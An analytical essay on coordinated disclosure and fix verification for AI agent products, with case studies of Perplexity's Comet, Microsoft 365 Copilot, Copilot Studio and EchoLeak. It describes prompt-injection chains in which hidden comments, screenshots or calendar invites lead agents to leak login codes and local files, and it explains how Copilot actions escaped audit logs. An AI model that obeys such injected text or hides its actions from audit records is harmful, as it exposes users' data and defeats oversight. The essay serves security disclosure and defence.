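# Reproducing and verifying a reported vulnerability in a third-party AI product before a fix is confirmed

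## How a reported flaw in an AI product is normally handled

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a security weakness in a product (the reporter) tells the company that makes the product (the vendor), gives the vendor time to fix the weakness, and agrees with the vendor on when to publish. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated such cases since 1988. CERT/CC describes the process in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, the revised web edition of a report that the Software Engineering Institute (2017) published.

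The process developed around ordinary software. Reporters now also use it for AI products that act on a user's behalf. Most of it carries over, but the step of checking that the repair worked carries over badly.

### A mail assistant and how it goes wrong

An AI assistant that can read a person's mail and send messages for them is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model alone cannot open a mailbox. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, supplies a list of functions that the model may request. These functions are called tools, and they include listing the unread messages, opening a message and sending one.

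An agent is a model connected to tools through a harness. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the harness sends the model the request and the list of tools. The model requests the unread messages by writing a line of text in an agreed format. The harness recognises the format, checks that the assistant has permission, fetches the messages and adds their text to the model's input. The model then produces either another tool request or the summary.

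The problem arises because the model receives the user's request and a stranger's email in the same stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from other content. A stranger can therefore write an email containing instructions for the assistant, for instance to send copies of recent messages to an outside address. If the model responds with a send request and the harness carries it out, the copies go to that address, even though the user asked only for a summary. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. The attacker needs neither a password nor access to the vendor's servers.

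The same email may succeed on one run and fail on the next, partly because most products deliberately use some randomness when generating a model's text.

### From report to publication

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness and deployment. The table below follows its division of labour, with the retest in a separate row. A coordinator is an outside body, such as CERT/CC, that helps the parties deal with each other. The customer, which CERT/CC calls the "deployer", is whoever has to install the fix.

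| Stage | Reporter | Vendor | Coordinator, if there is one | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Sends the report | Receives it | Receives it | |
| Validation | Answers questions | Checks the claims | Checks the claims | |
| Triage | | Ranks the report against other work | Ranks it against other cases | |
| Remedy | | Prepares a patch or workaround | Keeps several vendors in step | |
| Retest | Confirms the fix | | | |
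| Publication | Publishes an advisory | Publishes an advisory | Publishes an advisory | Reads it |
| Deployment | | | | Installs the fix |

CERT/CC's *Report Validation* advises analysts to settle scope first, because a report that would be out of scope even if true needs no further checking. The analyst then presumes the report credible and tries to replicate its main claims. The report is validated if the vendor, or an analyst who is neither the reporter nor the vendor, confirms the vulnerability. If neither does, the analyst weighs signs such as whether the report has enough detail for someone else to repeat the attack. Screenshots and videos may support the written steps but cannot replace them. This is sound advice for agents in particular, since a video shows one run, presumably one that worked. An analyst who cannot reproduce the problem should promptly tell the reporter exactly what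 they tried.

CERT/CC's *Analysis and Remediation* takes its definitions of remediation and mitigation from the US Department of Defense. Remediation eliminates the vulnerability, while mitigation lessens its impact without removing it. The page also warns developers that a report often describes only one of several paths an attacker could take to a weakness, so they should look for the others before settling on a repair. A patch that blocks only the reporter's example may not stop a variant, which is a changed version of the exploit that relies on the same weakness.

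The retest is less firmly established than anything else in the table. CERT/CC does not count it as a phase but lists it under remediation, as a task for the reporter. In the ideal sequence in CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the reporter "may test the patch before public release" and pass the findings to the vendor. This test is optional, and not every reporter wants to do it. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* notes that people who use the software themselves have a reason to see the problem through to a fix, while a researcher who came across it in passing may prefer to report it and move on.

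Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026) describes a process for the electric-vehicle charging industry in which the analyst asks the researcher to validate the patch when possible, and a test lab is on standby in case the researcher or the vendor stops responding. CERT/CC may also offer independent testing when a vendor and a reporter disagree about whether a vulnerability exists.

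A coordinator has another use with AI products because many of them run on the same few models. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny of the Software Engineering Institute observes that a person who reports a problem in one system is not checking which other vendors share it. CERT/CC can check this and notify the affected vendors together.

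### What a CVE records

A published vulnerability usually gets a CVE, a public identifier for that specific vulnerability. The CVE Program authorises organisations to assign these identifiers, and many of them are vendors cataloguing vulnerabilities in their own products. The program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, require a CVE record to name at least one product and to give the type or cause of the vulnerability, if the assigner can determine it. The record should also name the fixed versions.

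A record in the GCVE database shows how this works for software that customers install. It describes a flaw in GitLab, a platform for storing and reviewing code, through which an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The affected versions run from 16.0 up to 17.6.5, with two later ranges that end at 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. Customers can check their own server's version against these ranges to see whether it is affected.

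If the mail assistant runs only on the vendor's machines, customers get no such number. The CVE Program has a tag for such products, "exclusively-hosted-service", which appears in its *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024). The rules recommend disclosure and a CVE when a vulnerability could cause significant harm, or when people outside the vendor must act or assess their risk. A server-side change, made on the vendor's own machines, leaves customers with nothing to install, so the case for publishing is weaker and depends largely on the vendor's own view of the harm.

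Assigners give CVE identifiers to vulnerabilities whether or not a fix exists, so a CVE is not evidence of a repair. Even when a record names a fixed version, the vendor has often written the entry. The number of CVEs also does not show how many repairs failed, because after an incomplete fix the assigner may issue a new identifier or keep using the old one.

### Flaw or vulnerability

Security teams use "flaw" loosely for anything that needs fixing. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed restricting the term to unexpected model behaviour that falls outside the intent and scope the model's makers have defined. This includes biased output and many other failures that involve no attack. The CVE Program, by contrast, defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability.

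Neither term covers every error. Cattell and colleagues use the example of a spam filter. Users expect it to miss a message now and then, so a report of one missed message is of little use, but a report of an easy way past the filter is valuable.

Three reports about the mail assistant could all be titled "assistant misbehaves when reading email" and still describe different kinds of problem. If the assistant gets a sender's name wrong in a summary, that is an ordinary mistake. If a planted email makes it write the summary in verse, that is a flaw, because the vendor surely did not intend it, but it is hard to name a security policy that the verse violates. If the planted email makes it forward private mail, that is a vulnerability, because it breaches confidentiality.

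A vendor checks whether a report is in scope before judging whether it is credible, so whether it opens a case depends on whether the reporter has shown a vulnerability or some other kind of flaw. A security team that handles only vulnerabilities can close the report about verse without testing it, and would be following the CERT Guide's advice. Prompt injection is a borderline case. Cattell and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Microsoft's bounty programme excluded prompt injections unless they reached privileged information belonging to other users. Under a rule like that, scope depends on what the injected text achieves, and hence largely on which tools the agent can use.

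Under the CVE rules, assigners must not use the fact that a product is AI as the sole basis for their decision. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021) had asked, as a thought experiment, what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers, and this rule answers part of that question. However, the CVE Program advises against treating the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A vendor that screens incoming mail with an injection detector could cite that advice if the reporter shows only that a planted instruction got past the detector. The vendor's argument would be much weaker if the reporter shows mail leaving the account.

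Cattell and colleagues propose letting reporters appeal a vendor's decision to an independent panel, which would have the final say. The panel would judge each report against the vendor's published statement of what the system is for and what it does not cover. A vendor could therefore exclude flaws by writing a narrow statement. One of the paper's own sample exclusions puts prompt injections out of scope for a language model with no protections. The paper partly addresses this problem with a clause that would bring widespread uses into scope even if the vendor had not planned for them.

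### Where the flaw can sit

The forwarded mail has several possible causes, and the vendor can address more than one of them. The proof needed to confirm a fix depends on which ones it addresses.

One candidate for repair is the model's behaviour of producing a send request when given the planted text. The vendor can retrain the model or change the standing instructions that accompany every request. The fix is proven if the exploit and its variants, run many times under recorded conditions, succeed no more often than a limit set in advance. This kind of repair doesn't fit the definitions above. If retraining cuts the attack success rate (the share of runs in which the harmful effect occurs) from a hypothetical 40% to 2%, the vulnerability remains, so this is not remediation. It is not mitigation either, because a successful attack has the same impact as before.

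The harness is another. It carried out the send request without asking the user, to an address the user had never written to. A developer can add a rule that blocks such a call or holds it for approval. To prove the fix, the developer needs to show the changed code and a test in which the tester supplies the forbidden call directly, without a model, and the harness stops it. This is ordinary software testing, and its proof is much the easiest of the three to believe. According to the *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the CVE Program's AI working group emphasised that most issues arise in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves, so most of the work may also be in the harness.

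Another part of the product is the hosted service and its settings, including which mailboxes the assistant can open, whether approval is on by default, and which version of the model the vendor is running that week. Proof of a fix here is a dated retest on the live service, in an account configured like customers' accounts, together with the vendor's statement of what it changed and when. The configuration is easy to overlook. CERT/CC distinguishes a product from an instance, which is a particular deployment of it, and one can be vulnerable while the other is not. Similarly, the CVE rules normally treat an insecure default as a vulnerability, but not a well-documented change that an authorised user makes. Sending without approval would therefore normally count as a vulnerability if it is the default, but probably not if an administrator switched it on after reading the documentation.

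These places can belong to different companies. The firm that sells the mail assistant may rent its model from another firm. It can then rewrite the harness immediately but can only ask for a change to the model. CERT/CC faced an extreme form of this problem with a weakness common to all classifiers trained by gradient descent, a standard training method. The inventors of the method could not repair deployed systems, and nobody had a list of the developers who could.

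### Declared and confirmed fixes

A declared fix is a change that the vendor says has removed the flaw. A confirmed fix is a declared fix that has passed a named tester's retest against a stated criterion. Many public accounts use "fixed" for both.

With installed software, a tester can usually verify a fix directly. The tester keeps a copy of the old version, confirms that the exploit works on it, and then runs the same exploit on the new version. If it fails there, the patch explains the difference, because everything else is the same. The reported path to the weakness is then closed, though there may be others.

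That comparison is difficult with an agent because the old version is seldom available and a test of the new one is ambiguous. Cattell and colleagues note that users of hosted products cannot see which version they are on and that the problem is no longer reproducible after remediation. If the assistant merely summarises the planted email, the flaw may have been fixed, or the attack may have failed by chance on that run. An attack that works one time in five will fail a single retest four times out of five even if nothing has been repaired. The same ambiguity arises at validation, when a vendor's analyst tries the exploit twice, sees nothing and replies that the flaw could not be reproduced.

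A passing test result also doesn't stay valid indefinitely. Cattell and colleagues recommend that vendors keep the evidence from each accepted report and re-run it periodically, because a problem solved in one version of a model can return in a later one (a regression). On a hosted service, this can happen overnight without the customer installing anything.

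## Perplexity's Comet browser, declared fixed and found open again

Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent that reads pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms inside the user's logged-in accounts. Perplexity, an AI search company, launched it on 9 July 2025 for subscribers to a $200-a-month plan and made it free to everyone on 2 October, according to PPC Land's *comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. Between those dates, Brave, which makes a rival browser, reported a prompt-injection flaw in Comet, tested Perplexity's repairs and concluded that the flaw seemed to be fixed. Brave then tested again and found that the flaw was still there.

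### A summary that gave away a login code

Chaikin and Sahib write in *Agentic Browser Security* that they found the flaw while comparing Comet with the agent Brave was building for its own browser. When a user asked for a summary of a page, Comet passed part of the page to its language model without separating the user's request from the page's text. Anyone who could post a comment on a site like Reddit could therefore give the model instructions.

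In Brave's demonstration, a user opens a Reddit post and clicks the button to summarize it. One comment contains instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. The agent follows the instructions without any further action from the user. It looks up the user's email address on their Perplexity account page, starts a login so that Perplexity sends a one-time code, reads the code in the user's Gmail, and posts the address and code as a reply to the comment. Whoever planted the comment can then take over the Perplexity account.

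A tester can check whether this attack worked without interpreting anything the model writes, by looking under the comment for a reply that contains the address and a working code.

A missing reply is harder to interpret because any step in the chain can fail. One step relied on a quirk in how Perplexity's site handled its own web address, which got the agent past the existing login. If Perplexity had corrected only that quirk, the replies would have stopped even though Comet still followed instructions in strangers' comments. To rule this out, a tester would also have to check whether the agent opened the account page and whether a login code arrived in the mailbox.

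### Three retests

Brave published its own timeline of the case. The right-hand column below applies the distinction between declared and confirmed fixes.

| Date (2025) | Event | Standing of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave finds the flaw and reports it | None |
| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledges the report and makes a first fix | Declared |
| 28 July | Brave retests, finds the fix incomplete and sends more details | Failed a retest |
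| 11 August | Brave gives a week's notice of publication | Unknown |
| 13 August | Brave's final test finds that the flaw "appears to be patched" | Passed a retest, with no stated criterion |
| 20 August | Brave publishes | As on 13 August |
| Later, undated | Brave tests again, finds the attack not fully mitigated and reports it again | Failed a retest |

The 28 July result is the most solid of the three, because a single successful attack after a fix is enough to show that the fix is incomplete. Brave doesn't say whether it used the original comment or an altered one, so the first fix may have failed against the reported exploit or only against a variant.

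The 13 August result is much weaker, and Brave was right to qualify it with "appears". The timeline lists no second fix between the two tests. Perplexity presumably changed something after receiving the extra details, but neither company has published what changed or when. Brave also doesn't say how many times it ran the attack or what result would have counted as a pass.

Without run counts or a success rate for any of the tests, at least four explanations for the reversal remain open.

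It could have been chance. If the attack still worked one time in four on 13 August, five attempts in a row would all fail about 24% of the time. The number of clean runs needed depends on how often the attack worked before the fix, which Brave also did not publish.

Perplexity may instead have added a narrow filter that recognised something peculiar to Brave's example, such as its wording or the spoiler tag. The original comment would then fail every time, and repeating the test would only make the tester more confident, wrongly, that the vulnerability was fixed.

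A third possibility is that the repair was reasonably broad and Brave later used a different attack. Chaikin and Sahib mention several other ways to hide instructions, including white text on a white background and parts of a page's code that the browser does not display. If the later test used a similar method, the August result could have been correct for the attack Brave ran then.

Finally, this may have been a regression. Comet's model runs on Perplexity's servers, and the company could have changed it at any time after 13 August.

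Brave's update refers to "the kind of attack described here", which weakly suggests a filter or a variant rather than a plain repeat of the July exploit. Rerunning the July comment unchanged, alongside the attack that succeeded later, would have given better evidence. If the July comment worked again, the likely causes would be chance or a later change. If only the new attack worked, the August fix was probably too narrow or the new attack took a path the fix had never covered, and no one could tell which unless Perplexity disclosed what it had changed.

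### Perplexity's reply and Brave's interest

PPC Land quotes a statement from Perplexity's head of communications, who said "This vulnerability is fixed" and that the company had worked directly with Brave to identify and repair it. Brave's timeline supports the claim of cooperation, since Perplexity acknowledged the report and made a first change within two days. Brave's test on 13 August also supported the claim that the vulnerability was fixed, but its later update contradicts that claim.

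Some press coverage dropped the qualification. Thurrott's *Brave Discovers Security Vulnerability in Perplexity Comet* reported that Perplexity had fixed the issue, but Brave had written that it appeared to be patched.

On 22 October Perplexity's security team wrote that "Malicious Prompt injection remains an unsolved problem across the industry". The company knew of the problem because an audit it commissioned before launch had found four working injection techniques, according to Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026). The security team's statement is compatible with the claim that "this vulnerability" was fixed if the phrase means only the chain of steps that Brave demonstrated. But a user who reads "fixed" will probably think summarising a Reddit page is now safe, which Perplexity's security team was not claiming.

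Brave is not a neutral tester either. It says at the start of its post that it is developing its own agent, Leo, and it gains if Comet looks unsafe. This conflict of interest is little reason to doubt the original finding, which Perplexity accepted, and Brave did publish a favourable verdict on the fix before withdrawing that verdict. The conflict matters more for Brave's last result, that the attack still worked, because outsiders have only Brave's word for it and no counts to check it against.

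### More routes into the same browser

A week after Brave's publication, the security company LayerX reported that a specially written link could make Comet's assistant send out email and calendar data. Perplexity reportedly replied that it saw "no security impact" and marked the report "not applicable", so no one seems to have attempted a fix.

Brave returned to Comet in October. The browser lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. Chaikin and Sahib showed in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that text too faint for a person to notice could reach the model through these screenshots and act as instructions. Brave reported the vulnerability on 1 October and published its findings on 21 October. Its timeline lists no fix or retest.

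The screenshot attack is a variant of the July Reddit attack, because both depend on Comet mixing a stranger's text with the user's request. A filter that inspects a page's text would not catch words inside an image. Perplexity could therefore have fully fixed the Reddit attack and left this one open, and retesting with the Reddit comment would not have revealed it. Brave suspected that Comet used text-recognition software to read the images but could not be sure, because Comet's code is not public. For the same reason, an outside tester who sees an attack stop working usually can't tell which component the vendor changed.

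A dispute in November, over the browser's own code rather than prompt injection, shows how a quiet update can complicate matters further. Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks* (2025) reports that the security company SquareX told Perplexity on 4 November that hidden extensions built into Comet could run commands on the user's computer. SquareX received no reply and published on 19 November. It then observed that Perplexity had disabled the feature in an unannounced update.

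Perplexity called the claims "entirely false" and said the attack needed developer mode and the user's consent, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*. SquareX answered that outside researchers had replicated the attack. The demonstration would have failed for anyone who first tried it after the update, whichever company was right, so only a test on the older version could help decide between their accounts.

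### Zenity's retest of a block in the code

The fullest public record of a Comet retest comes from Zenity, a company that sells security products for AI agents. In March 2026, it announced PleaseFix, its name for a family of flaws in Comet and other browsers with agents (Zenity, 2026). One flaw let an attacker read files on the user's computer.

Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes the attack, which starts with a calendar invitation. When the user asks Comet to accept the meeting, instructions in the invitation send the agent to a website the attacker controls. Instructions on that site lead the agent to open a file on the user's computer and send its contents to the attacker's server in an ordinary page request.

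A tester can confirm the attack by checking whether the file's contents reach that server, and Zenity used a file of dummy credentials to do this. Comet's own messages did not reliably show whether the attack had worked. In one version, the browser displayed a warning after the data had left, and in another, which ran in the background, it displayed none. A tester who watched only the chat panel might have recorded the first version as a successful defence.

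Zenity says it developed the invitation using two of its own accounts, one as attacker and one as victim, and rewrote the text until the attack worked reliably across many ordinary requests. It gives no success rates. The invitation was tuned to Comet as it stood in October 2025, so a retest that only replays it against a changed version can understate what an attacker could achieve by rewriting it.

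Perplexity's repair made that concern less important for this flaw. Zenity reported it on 22 October 2025, and Perplexity reproduced it and rated it critical. On 23 January 2026, Perplexity issued a fix and asked Zenity to confirm it. The main change was in the browser's code, which now blocked the agent from opening local files regardless of the model's output, though the user could still open them. Perplexity also made the agent ask for confirmation more often before sensitive actions, which Zenity considered a useful but softer protection.

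A tester can check this block without an injection, as with the harness rule for the mail assistant. Before the fix, Comet would open local files if the user asked, so the tester could just ask it to open one.

The first fix was incomplete. On 27 January Zenity confirmed that the agent could no longer reach files by the route used in the attack, but also found that the block covered one way of writing a local file's address and not another. Zenity would have confirmed the fix if it had replayed only its original attack.

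Perplexity began work on the gap the same day, and Zenity extended its publication deadline from 90 to 120 days. A second patch followed on 11 February. Two days later, 114 days after the first report, Zenity reported that its internal testing had verified the repair. This is closer to a confirmed fix than anything in the Brave case, because it includes a named tester, a date and a description of what changed. Zenity did not publish a list of the forms of address it tried.

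Zenity's *PerplexedBrowser*, a companion post with the same main title, accordingly gave the flaw's status as "Fixed prior to public disclosure". That status covers the attack on local files. A second attack in the family used the agent to get into the user's unlocked account in the password manager 1Password, which a block on local files does not prevent. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* notes that some of the protections still needed manual configuration, so a retest could give different results depending on the user's settings.

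The local-file fix did not hold either. In *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, a later, undated account, Zenity says it bypassed the block twice. The first bypass was the gap it found in January. The second used a small addition to the file's address and does not appear in the March timeline. Zenity doesn't date the second bypass, but it probably came after 13 February, since Zenity is unlikely to have verified a fix it already knew how to bypass. Zenity says it reported the additional bypasses to Perplexity, but does not say whether Perplexity closed the second one.

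In August 2026, Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury showed at the Black Hat security conference how a calendar invitation could take over a whole computer through Comet. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* attributes this to Comet's access to local files. It reports that Perplexity has since fixed the flaw but names no one who retested the fix.

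## Microsoft Copilot, where fixes happen on the vendor's servers

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that comes with Microsoft's office suite, answers questions using an organisation's mail and documents. It runs on Microsoft's servers, where Microsoft can change it at any time without telling anyone, so a tester can't keep an old version to compare with the new one. With Perplexity, a tester could in principle do this, because the company put its block on local files into a browser that people install.

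In 2025, two outside teams reported that Copilot products were leaving gaps in the audit log, the record of who opened or changed what. Someone inside the organisation, or an attacker using an employee's account, could therefore act without the log recording it. Neither case involved a planted instruction.

### From an unreliable log to a repeatable test

Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, found the vulnerability by accident on 4 July 2025. He explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that he wanted Copilot to produce log entries so that he could test a feature his company was building. Sometimes Copilot summarised a file, but the log did not show that Copilot had opened the file.

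According to Microsoft's documentation, the system logs Copilot interactions automatically once an organisation enables auditing. But a vendor's analyst could easily miss an intermittent gap in the logs, so Korman looked for a way to cause one. He found that he only had to ask Copilot not to link to the file it was summarising.

Anyone with a Copilot licence could now repeat the test by asking for a summary without a link, checking that the answer contains material from the file, and looking for the file in the log. Korman also ruled out one innocent explanation, that Copilot was reusing a file it had already opened for that user, because the request worked on any file.

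Korman describes the log as empty, while heise's *AI assistant* describes an empty log entry. If Copilot did write an entry but left out the file, a tester whose only pass criterion was that an entry existed would have missed the fault.

Korman doesn't say how often the request worked, and it may not reproduce everything he first saw. The log may have taken its file names from the links in Copilot's answers, so that any answer without a link left a gap. That would explain both the accidental and the deliberate gaps, but Microsoft has not published the cause. If the accidental gaps had another cause, a fix could pass Korman's test without closing them. Checking for them would take many ordinary requests, each matched against the log. Korman could not publish a screenshot of an accidental gap because Copilot had removed the conversation from his chat history.

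### A status of "reproducing" while the product changed

Korman reported the flaw to the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which handles such reports and shows reporters the status of their case online. According to Microsoft's guide for reporters, staff first reproduce the problem and rate its severity. They then send the case to engineers for a possible fix, and its status changes to "Develop".

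| Date (2025) | What MSRC showed or told Korman | What Korman did or saw |
|---|---|---|
| 4 July | | Finds the gap and reports it |
| 7 July | Status is "reproducing" | |
| 10 July | Status is still "reproducing" | Returns to add evidence and finds that Copilot's behaviour has changed |
| Soon afterwards | Status changes to "develop", without explanation | Had asked what was happening |
| 2 August | A full fix will arrive on 17 August, and he may publish from 18 August | Asks when Microsoft will issue a CVE |
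| 14 August | Microsoft has no plans to disclose the flaw | Objects |

On 10 July Korman feared that Microsoft had used his report to fix the flaw and would now tell him it could not reproduce it. Microsoft never told him that. heise concluded that Microsoft had apparently rolled out a fix without announcing it. That is plausible, although the later promise of a "full fix" suggests that the July change was only a partial one. It could also have been an unrelated update. The change came more than five weeks before the date Microsoft gave for the fix, and Korman could no longer count on demonstrating the flaw as he had reported it.

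Someone else checked the final fix. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), published on 22 August, describes a single request for a summary with no link and no reference to the file. The audit record listed the files Copilot had used. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the post reports no run of the same request before the fix and so doesn't show that the log in that organisation had ever failed. The post also says that the compliance record, a separate copy of each conversation kept in the user's mailbox, seemed to have a new layout. Microsoft may have changed it as part of the fix or for some other reason.

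Korman later learned that Michael Bargury of Zenity had shown the same fault at the Black Hat conference in August 2024, and concluded that Microsoft had left it open for a year. He is probably right, but Microsoft could also have fixed the fault after the talk and later reintroduced it, and no public record would show which happened.

### Why Microsoft issued no CVE and sent no notice

When Korman asked about a CVE, MSRC first answered that Microsoft assigns CVEs when customers must act to stay protected. MSRC said Copilot would receive this change automatically, so it would not assign one.

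That had once been Microsoft's practice. *Anatomy of a Cloud-Service Security Update* (2022) explains that Microsoft gave cloud flaws a CVE when it wanted customers or the industry to act. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft announced that critical cloud flaws would get CVEs even if customers had nothing to do. The first answer may have come from older guidance. An undated Azure page, *Understanding Service Health communications for Azure vulnerabilities*, also ties CVE numbers to flaws that require customer action.

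Korman sent MSRC a link to its own policy. MSRC replied that it had rated the flaw "important", one step below "critical", and so would not issue a CVE. Korman accepts that this fits the 2024 policy, but nobody had told him the rating until then. Microsoft had probably decided on it weeks earlier, since under the guide only cases rated important or critical go on to development.

Korman objects to the policy. Under the CVE rules, outsiders' need to assess their risk is reason enough to assign an identifier, and he argues that customers had that need. I think he has the stronger argument, because a server-side change can make the log correct from now on but can't restore entries that Copilot never wrote. A company investigating a departed employee's activity in July 2025 had nothing to install, but it needed to know that its log might be incomplete. Companies that use the log to meet health-privacy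 rules were in the same position.

Microsoft could have published Korman's flaw without bothering customers much, because it lets them filter out CVEs that require no action. The 2024 post acknowledges that some customers don't want to spend time on these CVEs, which is a reasonable argument against announcing every cloud repair. In Korman's account, Microsoft cited the severity rating as its reason for withholding the CVE and gave no separate reason for not telling customers.

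The AI Incident Database entry *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry* lists the flaw as Incident 1218 and gives 17 August as the date of the fix. Its only source is Korman's own report, so it adds no independent evidence that the flaw was fixed.

Microsoft has kept publishing critical cloud flaws. CrowdStrike's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026) includes one in Azure Cloud Shell that required no customer action. A flaw like Korman's would still fall below the threshold for a critical rating.

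### Datadog's retest passes, then fails

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. While researching a different problem with it, the monitoring and security company Datadog noticed that some changes to an agent's settings did not appear in the Microsoft 365 log. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Datadog Security Labs, 2026) describes how the company tested this.

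Microsoft publishes a list of the administrative actions that the log should record. Datadog created a new agent and performed several of these actions on it. It changed the settings for authentication and for App Insights (a service that can store the agent's conversations), shared the agent and published it. After 30 minutes, the log held only two kinds of entry about Copilot Studio, one for the agent's creation and one for a general system call. Datadog searched again after 24 hours, its standard allowance for late entries, and four types of event were still missing.

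If Datadog hadn't waited, it could have mistaken a delay in logging for a failure to log. The two kinds of entry that did arrive also show that logging was on and that Datadog was looking in the right place.

Because these events were missing, the security team would not have seen someone with editing rights remove the agent's sign-in requirement, turn off the storage of conversations and publish the altered agent. That person could then have extracted the agent's data as an anonymous visitor, and the security team would have had no record of the conversation.

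Datadog first saw the gaps on 29 August 2025, checked that they persisted for several days, and reported them on 2 September. Microsoft reproduced the problem by 15 September and rated it "important". On 2 October it asked Datadog whether the problem still occurred, and on 15 October Datadog replied that all four event types were now being logged. The fix was well confirmed by the standards of the Comet case, with a named tester, a date and a clear criterion, and lacked only a count of attempts.

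Datadog had also asked about a fifth event. On 4 November Microsoft replied that it was logging as intended and updated the documentation to say so. Because the documentation was the standard for the whole test, the update resolved the mismatch with no apparent change to the product.

Datadog tested again and reported on 13 November that two of the four events were missing. These record changes to an agent's authentication and to its App Insights settings, the changes an attacker would most want to hide. In December Microsoft said another fix was due by 15 January. On 16 January 2026 Datadog found that one of the two events was being logged some of the time. It sent more test data, and on 2 March Microsoft replied that its engineers could not replicate the behaviour. When Datadog published on 10 March, both events were still appearing only occasionally or not at all.

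The October result doesn't quite establish that this is a regression, as Datadog calls it, because the two events may never have been fully repaired. If each had a 50% chance of appearing in the log, trying each once would have found both a quarter of the time. Luck could have misled Microsoft's engineers in the same way. Or the January change may have worked in their test environment but not in Datadog's account. That would explain why Microsoft was preparing a fix in December but didn't see the problem in March.

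A language model's randomness probably isn't the cause here, because a person changes these settings directly and no model decides whether to write the log entry. An ordinary hosted service can apparently be inconsistent enough on its own to make a retest unreliable.

Datadog's article shows how quickly a passing test result goes out of date. Its advice on detecting attacks still describes the two events as "now logging correctly", a phrase most likely left over from an earlier draft.

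### Testing without a version number

A tester who still has the old version can check the test procedure as well as the product. After 10 July, Korman could no longer use the earlier Copilot, so if the log now recorded the file, he could not rerun his test there to confirm that his prompt and account settings were still right.

The date of the repair is uncertain too. Datadog says the events went unlogged from at least 29 August to 25 September, and that Microsoft had fixed the logging by 5 October. Customers therefore know only to within ten days when they could trust the log again, and only because Datadog published the dates. With installed software, they could look up when their administrator applied the patch.

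Unrelated changes are even harder to rule out. Microsoft's *MC1169075* (2025) announced that the same audit log would start recording administrators' management of Copilot agents, with a rollout from late October to mid-November. Datadog's passing test came just before that period, and its failing test came near the end. The notice concerns a different administration tool, and nobody has shown a connection. If Copilot had numbered releases, a tester could have tried the versions before and after the change. In products where a model does affect the result, an unannounced model update is another possible cause.

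A dispute over Microsoft's Azure cloud shows that the problem extends beyond AI. Windows Report's *Researcher Claims Microsoft Silently Patched Azure Backup for AKS Vulnerability* describes how Justin O'Leary told Microsoft in March 2026 that a user with a low-privileged backup role could take administrative control of a cluster of machines. Microsoft rejected the report in April. O'Leary then documented new permission checks and failed attempts at his own exploit, which he took as signs of a silent patch. Microsoft replied that "no product changes were made", according to *Microsoft rejects critical Azure vulnerability report, no CVE issued* (Sharma, 2026). Somebody with a copy of the March version could probably settle the dispute quickly.

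Repeating the same test on known dates, as Datadog did, is the best substitute an outsider has. It can show that the behaviour changed and roughly when, but not why. Datadog found the November failure only because it kept testing after the fix had passed the test.

### EchoLeak, a Copilot flaw that did get a CVE

The security company Aim Security found EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. EchoLeak is an indirect prompt injection by email, much like the attack on the hypothetical mail assistant. It could make Copilot send internal data outside the organisation without the user clicking on anything.

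Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports Aim co-founder Adir Gruss's account that Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and contacted MSRC. By his account, Microsoft attempted a fix in April, but further security issues around the flaw turned up in May. *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper on the case, dates the server-side fix to May. Microsoft and Aim both published on 11 June.

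Gruss said the whole process took five months, which he considered very long. Korman's flaw took about six weeks from the report to the date set for the fix. Gruss said it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain a new kind of vulnerability to them. His attack was also more complicated than Korman's, because it got past several defences in turn, including a filter meant to detect injected instructions. As with Brave's attack on Comet, fixing one step could have left the other weaknesses in place, which may be why the April fix was not enough.

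According to the CVE record reproduced by GCVE (2025), Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 9 April, the same month as the first attempted fix, and published the record in June. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high). These scores are separate from MSRC's case ratings, but they show how much two assessors can differ on one flaw. For cloud flaws, Microsoft promises a CVE only when it rates the flaw critical itself, so whether the public gets a record depends largely on Microsoft's own judgement.

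Customers still can't tell from the record when the repair reached them, because the field for the affected version contains only a dash. By contrast, the security company Intruder's listing for a flaw in the Copilot iPhone app specifies that every version before 2.111.4 is affected. For EchoLeak, customers have nothing to look up to find out whether their organisation was exposed in late April, and the record doesn't include Microsoft's attempted fix that month.

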